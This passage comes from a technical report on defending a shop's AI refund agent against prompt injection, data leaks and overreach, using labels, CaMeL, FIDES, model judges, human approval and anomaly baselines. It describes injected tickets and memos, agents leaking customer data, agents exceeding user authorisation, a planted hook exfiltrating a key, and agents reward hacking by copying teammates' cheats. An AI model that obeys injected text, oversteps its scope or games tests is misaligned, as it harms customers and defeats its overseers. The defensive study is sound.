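| Who approves the rule | Head of logistics | Head of customer support |
| Where it applies | Emails to the courier's claims address | issue_refund only |
| When it applies | While a missing-parcel ticket is open | After the gateway has found the order among the customer's own orders |

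Ordinary code should carry out both exceptions using the shop's own records. If the agent's model chose what to release, a malicious ticket could influence the choice. For the courier, the code would take the tracking number and address from the order system, put them in a fixed form and give the result a label that includes the courier.

Exceptions that mark data as trusted (endorsements) must stay separate from exceptions that make secret data public. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents and information flow, endorsing a secret value never makes it public. An endorsement also has no effect if untrusted data led the program to make it. Without this second rule, text in a ticket could cause the agent to mark that ticket as trusted.

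Every release is final, since no label follows the data into the courier's own systems.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) and FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), both from 2025, reduce over-tainting by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. They build on Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, in which one model can use tools and another reads the untrusted text.

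Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how CaMeL divides the job. For the refund agent, it might go like this:

1. A planning model receives the shop's instructions and descriptions of the tools, but none of the data. It writes a short program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables that the planning model never reads.
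3. When the program needs something from free text, it asks a quarantined model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of each value and passes this information on to any value derived from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments against the security policies, which, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, are small Python functions.

The program for a simple ticket might be:

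```
ticket   = read_ticket(current_ticket)
order    = quarantined_model("Which order is this about?", ticket)
customer = get_customer(ticket.customer)
reply    = quarantined_model("Draft a reply", ticket, order)
send_email(to=customer.email, body=reply)
```

The fake claims office could spoil the wording of the reply or make the quarantined model return the wrong order number. It couldn't add a second send_email call, because the program was complete before any model read the ticket. The policies have to deal with the wrong order number.

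This approach is less flexible because the planning model has to anticipate every kind of ticket and know the exact format of each tool's output before receiving any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results.

### How FIDES works

FIDES lets the agent plan as it goes. Its planner calls one tool at a time, and Costa and colleagues hide only the results that would make the context's label stricter:

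1. The planner calls read_ticket, and the tool's result arrives with labels on its fields.
2. Anna's message is untrusted, so FIDES stores it in a variable. The planner receives only the variable's name, and the context stays trusted.
3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a question about it.
4. If the planner needs the answer to decide what to do next, it can open the variable holding it. The context then takes on that variable's label.
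5. Before each tool call, FIDES replaces the variable names with the real values and checks their labels against the policy.

As in Trident, the question in step 3 can have a fixed set of answers. The shop might allow a refund to depend on a yes-or-no answer to "Does the customer want a refund?" even though the ticket is untrusted. An attacker can still cause a false yes, but can't use the answer to give the planner new instructions.

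FIDES variables work much like the stand-ins in tokenisation, and each one has a label. The isolated model still reads their contents, so the variables don't keep data from the model's provider.

Labels control the data in calls, but the choice of call can also reveal sensitive information. If the agent sent a courier one standard form for customers with unpaid bills and another for everyone else, the courier could tell from the form alone who owed money. Costa and colleagues accept this limit, because preventing all such leaks would mean blocking almost every outgoing message once the agent had read a secret.

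*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on some of these cases. FIDES caught 17 of 40 flows in which data indirectly influenced the agent's actions, and wrongly flagged 94 of 140 cases in which no protected data was passed on. The paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint, caught 37 and wrongly flagged one. But NeuroTaint relies partly on a language model's judgement, and also flagged all 14 harmless cases in which several sources covered the same topic.

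### Results and costs on AgentDojo

With GPT-4o and no defence, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on AgentDojo. FIDES reduced this to 21 without its policy checks and to zero with them. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
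| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The simple average of task completion across the four settings falls from 84% to 42% when the ordinary agent gets labels, and FIDES raises it to 50%. Many banking tasks fail by design because they ask the agent to read a file and follow whatever instructions it contains. With OpenAI's o1, which is better at planning, FIDES's completion rate was 16 points higher than that of an ordinary agent with the same checks, compared with 8 points higher with GPT-4o.

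The perfect security score also depended on accurate labels. AgentDojo doesn't label its data, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will use. If the shop forgot that customers can edit the name field in their records, FIDES would show the planner whatever an attacker wrote there.

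CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. With GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on the median task. *AttriGuard* (2026) found it between ten and a hundred times slower than no defence. *ToolFence* (2026) also found it much slower than simple filters and notes that CaMeL's programs are usually longer than ordinary tool requests. All three papers compared CaMeL with their own defences. A tenfold slowdown would be acceptable for email replies to customers but awkward in a live chat.

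### What later work has improved

These restrictions reduce task completion less in newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that a coordinating agent shares among four specialists. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

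They also found a gap in CaMeL's protection when agents work together. Suppose one agent reads a ticket and asks another to "send this summary to Anna", followed by the summary. The second agent treats the whole request, including any attack in the summary, as trusted instructions. In a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. All the remaining successful attacks used this gap.

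Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two channels. One holds the instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output. The other carries the data in variables that the receiving planner can't read, along with a record of each value's source. No attack succeeded, but the change lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points. These tests ran without any policies on data flow, so they measured whether attackers could redirect the agents, not whether sensitive data leaked. Every attack on GPT-5.5 also failed without a defence, so the benchmark can no longer show much about that model.

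Another improvement is to tell the planner about the labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, which is built on FIDES. Its planner receives the policy for each tool and must justify opening a variable before it does so. It can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. But a person who overlooks a malicious line in an email endorses that line too.

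Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparisons overstate the drawbacks of labels. Many undefended agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, yet benchmarks treat them as if they needed no approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini and no human approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks, the same agent with labels 35.5%, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. The argument is fair for companies that would otherwise require those approvals, but not for those whose agents already run unattended. The checks also don't catch honest mistakes, which a human reviewer might.

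APPA concentrates on what an agent can do after a refusal. The agent looks for an approved way to continue, such as a ruling on that exact call or a registered function that removes the sensitive parts. It can also read untrusted text in a temporary branch, which takes on the stricter label, returns an answer from a fixed list and then disappears. The main context's label stays the same, but hostile text can still make the branch return a wrong answer from the list.

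APPA checks the label a call would produce as well as the agent's current label. Checking only the current label would allow a tool to read a secret file and email it in one step, because the agent hasn't read anything secret before the call.

Kravchenko and colleagues report that agents using APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks and that no attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The lead author works for the software company Archestra, and one of the two test sets was the team's own.

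### A refusal can give something away

A blocked call can still leak data. Suppose a ticket leads the refund agent to look up a list of names. If the gateway returns "not permitted" for real customers and "no such customer" for everyone else, the agent learns who shops there without reading any records. At an online pharmacy, that could be sensitive. Each response reveals up to one bit, so 20 responses could distinguish among about a million possibilities.

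*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a gap in systems that track only successful calls. A refused call returns no data to label, so a later email that mentions what the agent learned from the refusal looks harmless.

Chinaei's defence, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), keeps a graph of the agent's calls, the data they returned and the calls ARM refused. After refusing a call, ARM links it to the next call, which the refusal may have influenced, and blocks any call that such a link leads to. The graph also tracks trust through chains of calls and for separate fields of a record, so an agent could use a contact's verified name but not the unverified email address in the same record.

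In the test, ARM blocked three attacks that a simple history check had missed, and each decision took under a millisecond. But Chinaei built the three attacks by hand to suit ARM's three extra abilities, and didn't measure false alarms, which could be common. If the agent repeated a refund after a timeout and the gateway refused the second request, ARM would also block the email telling Anna that her money was on its way. As the paper describes the rule, that block would count as a new refusal and could stop the next call too. An attacker could also wait a few steps before using what the agent had learned.

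A gentler approach is to control what each refusal reveals. The shop's refund rule already gives the same ruling whether an order is missing or belongs to somebody else, and the agent should get the same message in both cases. The detailed reason can go in the log. If a refusal has to depend on secret data, the gateway can give the message the same label as that data, so the usual checks apply to whatever the agent writes next. A limit on refusals per ticket would stop long runs of guesses.

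### The right recipient for the wrong purpose

A list of permitted readers doesn't record what the data is for, which matters as much under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as who receives it. Article 5 requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later for incompatible ones (purpose limitation). It also requires them to limit the data to what those purposes need (data minimisation). Article 25 requires companies to build these principles into their systems and gives pseudonymisation, which includes tokenisation, as an example. The regulation doesn't prescribe labels or any other design.

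For the shop, minimisation starts before the agent reads anything. On a missing-parcel ticket, get_customer should return the name, delivery address and order, not ten years of purchases. Purpose limitation can become a third part of the label, a set P of permitted purposes that combines in the same way as the readers:

(R₁, t₁, P₁) ⊔ (R₂, t₂, P₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, t₁ ⊔ t₂, P₁ ∩ P₂)

The shop also has to decide which fields each recipient may have for each purpose:

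| Data | Anna, to answer her ticket | Courier, to trace her parcel | Courier, to plan its advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking number | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delivery address | Yes | Yes | No |
| Purchase history | Yes | No | No |
| Her remark about a knee operation | Yes | No | No |

The courier is a permitted recipient in the last two columns and already has Anna's address, but it shouldn't get the address again for advertising or learn about her operation while looking for a parcel. The GDPR also sets stricter conditions for health data.

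Telling the model about such rules isn't enough. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (August 2026), Dong, Lu and colleagues gave five DeepSeek and Claude models a made-up customer's age, gender, income and occupation, and asked them to draft the details of a product offer. The models were allowed to access this information but not to include it in the draft. In most sessions, they also saw a memo from an untrusted source claiming, with varying force, that the offer needed the information.

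In 60 of 120 sessions, the models included at least some of the sensitive data in their calls. This happened in 40 of the 90 sessions in which the instructions asked them to limit or withhold it. The strictest instructions reduced the rate to 8 in 30. Under those instructions, both DeepSeek models leaked nothing, while the three Claude models, all older than the current ones, leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. A model that leaked usually copied most of the four details. The text accompanying the call often gave no sign of a problem, so a monitor has to check the call's arguments.

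Dong and colleagues built a monitor that searches a call's arguments for protected values just before the call runs. It checks whether each value may go to that destination, in that field, for that purpose. The shop's software supplies the purpose and destination, so a false claim in a memo can't change them. The monitor also recognises derived values that somebody has registered in advance. For example, if the shop turns an income of 175,000 dollars into the registered category "premium", the monitor can treat "premium" as income data.

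In a replay of 12 recorded sessions, the monitor blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three authorised ones. This shows that the mechanism works, but it is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform with a live agent. The paper also gives no results for its planned comparison with DLP. The monitor can't detect a free paraphrase or a calculation that nobody registered. It is in effect a DLP filter that takes account of purpose, so it suits structured fields much better than free text.

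The shop can avoid most of this difficulty with the courier by having ordinary code write the email instead of the model. The agent would call a new tool, report_missing_parcel, with only an order number. The gateway would check that the order belongs to the ticket's customer, and the code would fill in a fixed form with the tracking number and delivery address, leaving no field where the model could mention Anna's knee.

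## Deciding the calls that rules cannot settle

With a fixed form, one kind of email no longer needs judgement, but other calls still do. Suppose a customer writes that he posted his parcel nine days ago and attaches a photo of the receipt, but the warehouse has no record of the parcel. The refund policy returns "ask", because no rule can distinguish a lost parcel from a false claim.

The shop can handle such a call in four ways:

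| What to do | When it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the call | The agent has a safer route, or staff can do the job by hand | Honest customers don't get their money |
| Ask a second model | There are too many calls for people, and mistakes are cheap | Hostile text may mislead it too |
| Ask a person | Calls are few and mistakes expensive | People stop reading the requests |
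| Hold the effect and decide later | More evidence is on its way, and nobody needs the result yet | Later steps may depend on the result |

Refusing every doubtful call is the simplest choice, but it can make an agent useless. In AgentBouncer's tests, it cut task completion to 8.2%. A refusal does less damage if the agent can try something else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a 2026 account of how the company's coding agent can work without constant approvals, describes giving a blocked agent the reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

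### Sorting calls by harm and reversibility

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. Rules that forbid actions apply first, then rules that allow them, and a person decides the rest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) combines both factors in one scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

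For the refund agent, the sorting might look like this:

| Call | Can the shop undo it? | Likely harm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_ticket, or get_customer for the ticket's customer | Nothing to undo while the data stay with the agent | Very small | Rules |
| fetch_url for a listed page | No, but the request contains nothing private | Very small | Rules |
| send_email to the ticket's customer | No, but a correction can follow | Small, unless the reply makes a false promise | Rules check the address and a model checks the text |
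| issue_refund, parcel returned | Rarely | Up to 200 euros | Rules |
| issue_refund, no record of the parcel | Rarely | Up to 200 euros | One person, or hold it until the parcel arrives |
| A refund that takes a customer above 400 euros in 30 days | Rarely | Grows with each refund | One person |
| A refund that takes a customer above 1,000 euros in 30 days | Rarely | Over 1,000 euros in total | Two people |

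Most calls never leave the first few rows, which keeps the expensive methods for the few calls that need them.

### What a model judge should see

A model judge is a second language model that decides whether to allow an agent's calls. In Claude Code's auto mode, it replaces the user who would otherwise click "approve". Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project skip the judge. Everything else goes through a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking, and the judge reasons at length only about the calls this check flags.

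The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages because an agent can produce a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user approved the action earlier. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as web pages, because an attacker's text usually enters there and might mislead the judge as well as the agent.

If the agent cancels "job abc123", a judge without tool results can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up. Even so, when Anthropic gave the judge everything, the judge did worse on a test of agents exceeding their instructions. A judge that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

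The shop can't copy this design, because auto mode trusts the user's messages and the refund agent gets its messages from customers. The shop's judge should get the exact call, the returns policy, and facts from the shop's own records, such as earlier refunds and warehouse scans. When it checks an email, it must read text that a ticket may have influenced, so it should only be able to block the email or pass it to a person. It should never be able to permit something the rules forbid.

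### Published error rates

Anthropic tested its judge on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user allowed. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

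Error rates are much higher when the request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks that deliberately left the target or the risk unclear. The judge missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it evaluated and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Including actions that never reached the judge, 81.0% of out-of-scope actions got through. Over a third of all changes were file edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't send to the judge, and agents often edited a file when the appropriate command wasn't available.

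Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks in November to find out why judges fail. They recorded the actions of three coding agents and had each product's judge rule on those actions again, this time with a sentence stating exactly what the user had authorised, such as deleting only test files that belong to Alex.

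| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. No judge could have known these rules, and stronger models didn't reliably do better. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the scope stated, they attempted no out-of-scope actions. The sentences stating the scope came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than a busy user's would be. Still, a team that wants better decisions should probably improve its written instructions before paying for a better judge.

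Once the scope was clear, facts about the target also helped the judges. A command to cancel job 4471 doesn't show whose job it is. In a common test set-up with several models, judges missed 60% of wrongful job cancellations without the earlier tool results and 4% with them. This finding conflicts with Anthropic's reason for hiding those results. A sensible compromise is for ordinary code to look up the job's owner in a trusted record and give the judge only that field.

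Yang and colleagues also found that Codex's judge sometimes approved actions it had rated as lacking authorisation. In one run with the scope stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium risk, usually because they were small or reversible. The shop could have the judge rate authorisation and risk separately, then use a fixed rule to combine the ratings.

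A judge can also look strict when it has failed to answer. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested judges on pairs of situations in which the same action, such as a refund, was allowed under one set of permissions and forbidden under another. When they asked one small model for a detailed structured answer, it gave no usable ruling on at least 117 of 160 cases. Each failure blocked the action, so a count of blocked actions would have made the judge look excellent. Requiring a fixed answer format solved that problem.

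A second judge can catch wrong approvals, but it can also block many lawful requests. In another of their tests, of 1,215 requests from published access policies, the best judge wrongly approved one. A second judge with a veto caught that mistake but also rejected 171 lawful requests that the first had allowed.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when harmful calls are rare. Suppose two of the refund agent's 10,000 daily calls are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of harmful calls but also flags 1% of harmless ones. The share of its flags that are real is:

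(2 × 0.9) / (2 × 0.9 + 9,998 × 0.01) = 1.8 / 101.8 ≈ 1.8%

That is about 102 flags a day, which would take 3.4 hours to review at two minutes each. The reviewer would dismiss about 55 harmless calls for every harmful one, and the judge would still miss a harmful call about every five days.

| Judge | Calls checked a day | Flags | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, flags 1% of harmless calls | 10,000 | 102 | 1.8% | 3.4 hours |
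| Anthropic's measured rates: catches 83%, flags 0.4% | 10,000 | 42 | 4.0% | 1.4 hours |
| Catches 90%, flags 1%, but checks only emails | 500 | 7 | 27% | 14 minutes |

The last row assumes that both harmful calls are emails and that rules settle everything else. Sending the judge fewer calls helps far more here than making it more accurate. The figures also assume that reviewers recognise the harmful calls they receive, which is doubtful.

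### Asking a person

NIST compares approval requests to an attack on two-step logins, in which thieves who have a password send login requests to the owner's phone until the owner gives in and approves one. An agent that asks for approval too often has the same effect, even without an attacker, and an approval is then no longer evidence that anyone made a decision.

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's first report and 97% in its August report. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test people directly, Anthropic replaced one prompt during a coding session with the text of an obviously dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

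Anthropic sells the product that won, and the testers had little to lose because they were working on someone else's code in a test environment. Careful staff checking real payments would presumably do better. But these limitations do not easily explain the drop over a session, which is a reason to limit how many requests one person handles in a row.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reported problems partly to user review. In 80 of them, users had switched off the review prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to their files.

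Letting users set their own rules doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day, which took about 11 minutes on average. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who reviewed every action individually approved 40% of these. Those who first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that were referred back to them. A rule that only returns "ask" postpones the decision, so the shop should also tell reviewers what would justify approval. For a missing parcel, that might be a tracking number the courier recognises.

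### What makes approval work better

People seem to engage more when approving a plan in advance than when approving each step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual requests. Part of the gap may be that people reject plans they only want to improve. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that bundle related actions into one decision, and others that let the reviewer edit a call as well as accept or reject it. The shop could put the day's missing-parcel refunds on one list for afternoon review. The gateway would then allow only the refunds on the approved list and rerun the rules on any that the reviewer had edited.

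The content of the request also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions using four different screens. In one example, a user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows the file contains raw invoice rows.

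| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Plus the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Plus the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The improvement from the third screen to the fourth could be chance, but the overall trend is clear. On the shop's approval screen, the consequence might read: "This pays 80 euros for a parcel the warehouse has not received, and brings this customer's refunds this month to 430 euros." The gateway should generate that sentence from the shop's records. Putting a model's recommendation first would encourage the automation bias that the EU AI Act's oversight rule warns about.

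Better screens do not always make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's work that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but often did not make the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same whether or not they were good at finding the defects in a task. For refunds, the shop can require the decisive check by enabling the "approve" button only after the reviewer has entered the courier's tracking status.

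An approval must also cover exactly the call that runs. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft, describes a signed token that ties each approval to a person, agent, session, tool, set of arguments, scope and expiry time. In replays of recorded runs, the token stopped every attempt by a different agent or a later session to use an old approval. It didn't help when the approved command had an unexpected effect. In 9 of 20 runs, a command to save code changes ran exactly as the user had approved it, but a script already in the project added an unrelated file edit.

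Binding works better for refunds, because "pay 80 euros to the original card for order 99120" describes nearly everything that will happen. The shop should make each approval valid for one payment and have the gateway check the rules again just before it pays.

For large sums, the shop can require approval from a second reviewer. If each reviewer wrongly approved 24% of harmful requests and their mistakes were independent, both would approve only about 6%. But two reviewers reading the same screen will often make the same mistake, and each may rely on the other to be careful. The second reviewer should therefore start from the payment and warehouse records, without knowing what the first decided.

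### Running a command before approving it

People and model judges both struggle with commands whose text doesn't reveal their effects. For example, "make clean" may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper. Like Tether, it tries out each command in a sandbox, but it uses a model judge instead of fixed rules to decide whether to approve the command. The judge gets a short report of the files changed, secrets read and connections attempted.

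In a test with 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool hid something destructive, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 35.3% with the best existing system. Each task also had a harmless twin that used the same command. Caper's judge blocked 62% of the twins without the report and 1% with it. When the judge had to predict the effects from the files instead, harm fell just as much, but the judge still blocked 62% of the twins.

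Caper keeps the network switched off during these trial runs because it can't take back a message that has left the sandbox. A malicious tool could also detect the sandbox and delay its attack until later. Neither benchmark included an attacker who tried this.

### Holding effects with Kairos

Caper decides after each command, but some evidence appears only several steps later. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) presents a reference monitor that can hold back an effect while the agent keeps working.

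One advantage of suspending calls is that a monitor can enforce more kinds of rules. A monitor that can only allow or refuse calls can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations no later event can undo. "Never pay more than 200 euros" is a safety property. "Every refund has a matching parcel, whichever comes first" is not, because a refund without a parcel becomes acceptable when the parcel arrives. Without the ability to suspend the refund, the monitor would have to require the parcel first, which is a stricter rule, or pay without knowing whether the parcel will arrive. A monitor that can hold the refund until the parcel arrives can enforce the original rule.

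In the paper's main example, an outsider's set-up guide tells a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code:

1. The agent writes the hook. No rule forbids this, but the instruction came from an untrusted source, so Kairos stages the change in a copy of the files that only the agent can use.
2. The agent continues and saves a version of the code, which runs the hook.
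3. The hook tries to send out a private key, and the policy refuses.
4. A judge, which can be a model or a person, reviews the held change together with what followed and discards it. The real project never contained the hook.

Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine and controls its file changes and network traffic, so a script the agent writes is treated the same way as a tool call. The policy refuses any of these effects that a rule forbids. It releases any other effect if the values that determine it, such as the recipient, come from trusted sources and the destination may receive the data. Only the remaining effects go to the judge, which can't overturn a refusal.

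On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% with no defence. When Hempel and colleagues had Kairos refuse every doubtful effect instead of holding it to judge later, attack success barely changed but task completion fell to 42.7%. The policy therefore provided nearly all the security, and holding doubtful effects let the agent complete more tasks.

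Attackers who rewrote their text over six rounds succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The attacks that still worked targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's. Holding effects also lowered completion rates in open-ended work. Tasks that continued past one held effect were completed at 90% of their usual rate, and those that continued past two or more at 62%. These benchmarks used simulated tools connected through an adapter, so they tested the decisions more than the virtual machine.

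### What cannot wait

Kairos can stage a file change by applying it to a copy. It can also hold an outgoing request and give the agent a stand-in answer, if the agent needs only a confirmation. When the agent needs the real answer for its next step, Kairos can't hold the request and has to decide whether to allow it before sending it.

| Refund agent's tool | Can the gateway hold it? |
|---|---|
| read_ticket, get_customer | No, the agent needs the answer |
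| fetch_url | No, the agent needs the page, and the request itself sends data out |
| send_email | Yes, in a queue, with "email queued" as the stand-in answer |
| issue_refund | Yes, with "refund pending" as the stand-in answer |

Held effects can depend on one another. If the agent requests a refund and then emails the customer that the money is on its way, the gateway has to hold both and release or discard them together. If staff refuse the refund, the gateway also has to notify the agent, which would otherwise continue as if the payment were still pending.

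Holding a call is useful only if something will settle the question. It makes sense to hold a refund until a parcel arrives, but delaying a badly worded email by ten minutes achieves nothing unless someone or something checks it before it is sent. Each held refund therefore needs a deadline, perhaps 14 days, after which it goes to a person.

The agent's replies in a live chat can't wait long either, and Kairos doesn't hold them. If the shop moves its agent from email to chat, it can no longer use the queue and has to check each reply before the customer sees it.

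## Detecting misuse, cutting off access and recovering

The gateway can hold a doubtful refund, but some misuse is made up of calls that each look fine. A 40-euro refund on a returned parcel passes every rule, and so might 300 of them in a day. The shop has to look at many calls together to notice this kind of misuse, and then needs a way to cut the agent off and repair the damage.

### Patterns across many calls

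A baseline is a statistical description of what an agent normally does. Suppose the refund agent has paid a refund on 30% of its tickets over the past month. If that share, p, stays the same, n tickets should produce about np refunds, with a standard deviation (the typical variation around that number) of √(np(1 − p)). A common rule is to raise an alert when the number of refunds is three standard deviations from np.

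Comparing an agent's activity with a baseline quickly reveals only large changes. On a day with 500 tickets, the agent should pay about 150 refunds, with a standard deviation of about 10. If customers discover a trick that raises the share of tickets refunded from 30% to 40%, the day's total will be around 200, almost five standard deviations too high. But after the first hour, the agent will have paid about eight refunds instead of six, which could easily be chance.

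Baselines can also cover the order of calls. Suppose the agent follows one get_customer call with another only 2% of the time. If repeats were independent, three repeats in a row would follow about eight lookups in a million, or one every 250 days at the shop's volume. A longer run could mean somebody is using the agent to guess customers' names. It could also mean the database is slow and the agent keeps retrying, since failures tend to come in groups.

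Slow data removal is harder to notice because no single day looks unusual. Suppose the shop had let the agent write freely to the courier, and it normally sent 20 customers' details a day. An attacker who added three more would stay well within the daily variation of about 4.5. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up small excesses instead of judging each day separately:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − 20 − 1.5)

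Here x is the number of customers whose details went out today, and 1.5 is an allowance for ordinary variation. With three extra customers a day, S rises by 1.5 a day on average. An alarm at S = 22 would catch the leak after about two weeks, or about 40 customers, and would go off falsely about once every eight months. Statistics are most useful where the shop has no list to check against. In this case, it could compare the emails with the list of open parcel claims and notice the three without a claim on the first day.

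### Why baselines don't stay valid

An agent's normal behaviour can change suddenly for harmless reasons. A new model version might make 24 calls per ticket instead of 20, a revised prompt might make it check the delivery policy every time, and returns rise after Christmas. Any of these can set off alerts on every ticket. As with a model judge, most alerts would be false anyway because misuse is rare, and staff who suddenly get many more of them learn to ignore the rest.

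A baseline that adapts automatically can miss misuse that grows slowly. If the shop compares each day's refunds with those of the past 30 days, an attacker who increases refunds by 1% a day can double them in 70 days without any one day looking odd.

The shop can reduce both problems by keeping a separate baseline for each combination of model version, prompt version and type of ticket. Before it switches to a new version, it can run old tickets through that version with dummy tools to get a provisional baseline. Fixed limits, such as the cap on total daily refunds, should stay the same when the baseline changes.

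It could also compare copies of the agent that run the same version on similar tickets. This works when one copy goes wrong, but not when they all go wrong together.

### Why groups need watching

Agents can pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The behaviour was reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents were instructed not to write code around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, which usually labelled each piece "accepted" or "rejected".

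The main results come from separate experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent found in the shared file | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who then read the file still cheated. A trust layer that blocks a bad action but leaves it where other agents can read it may therefore spread instructions for it. Removing the rejected cheat seems the obvious remedy, though Vaid didn't test it.

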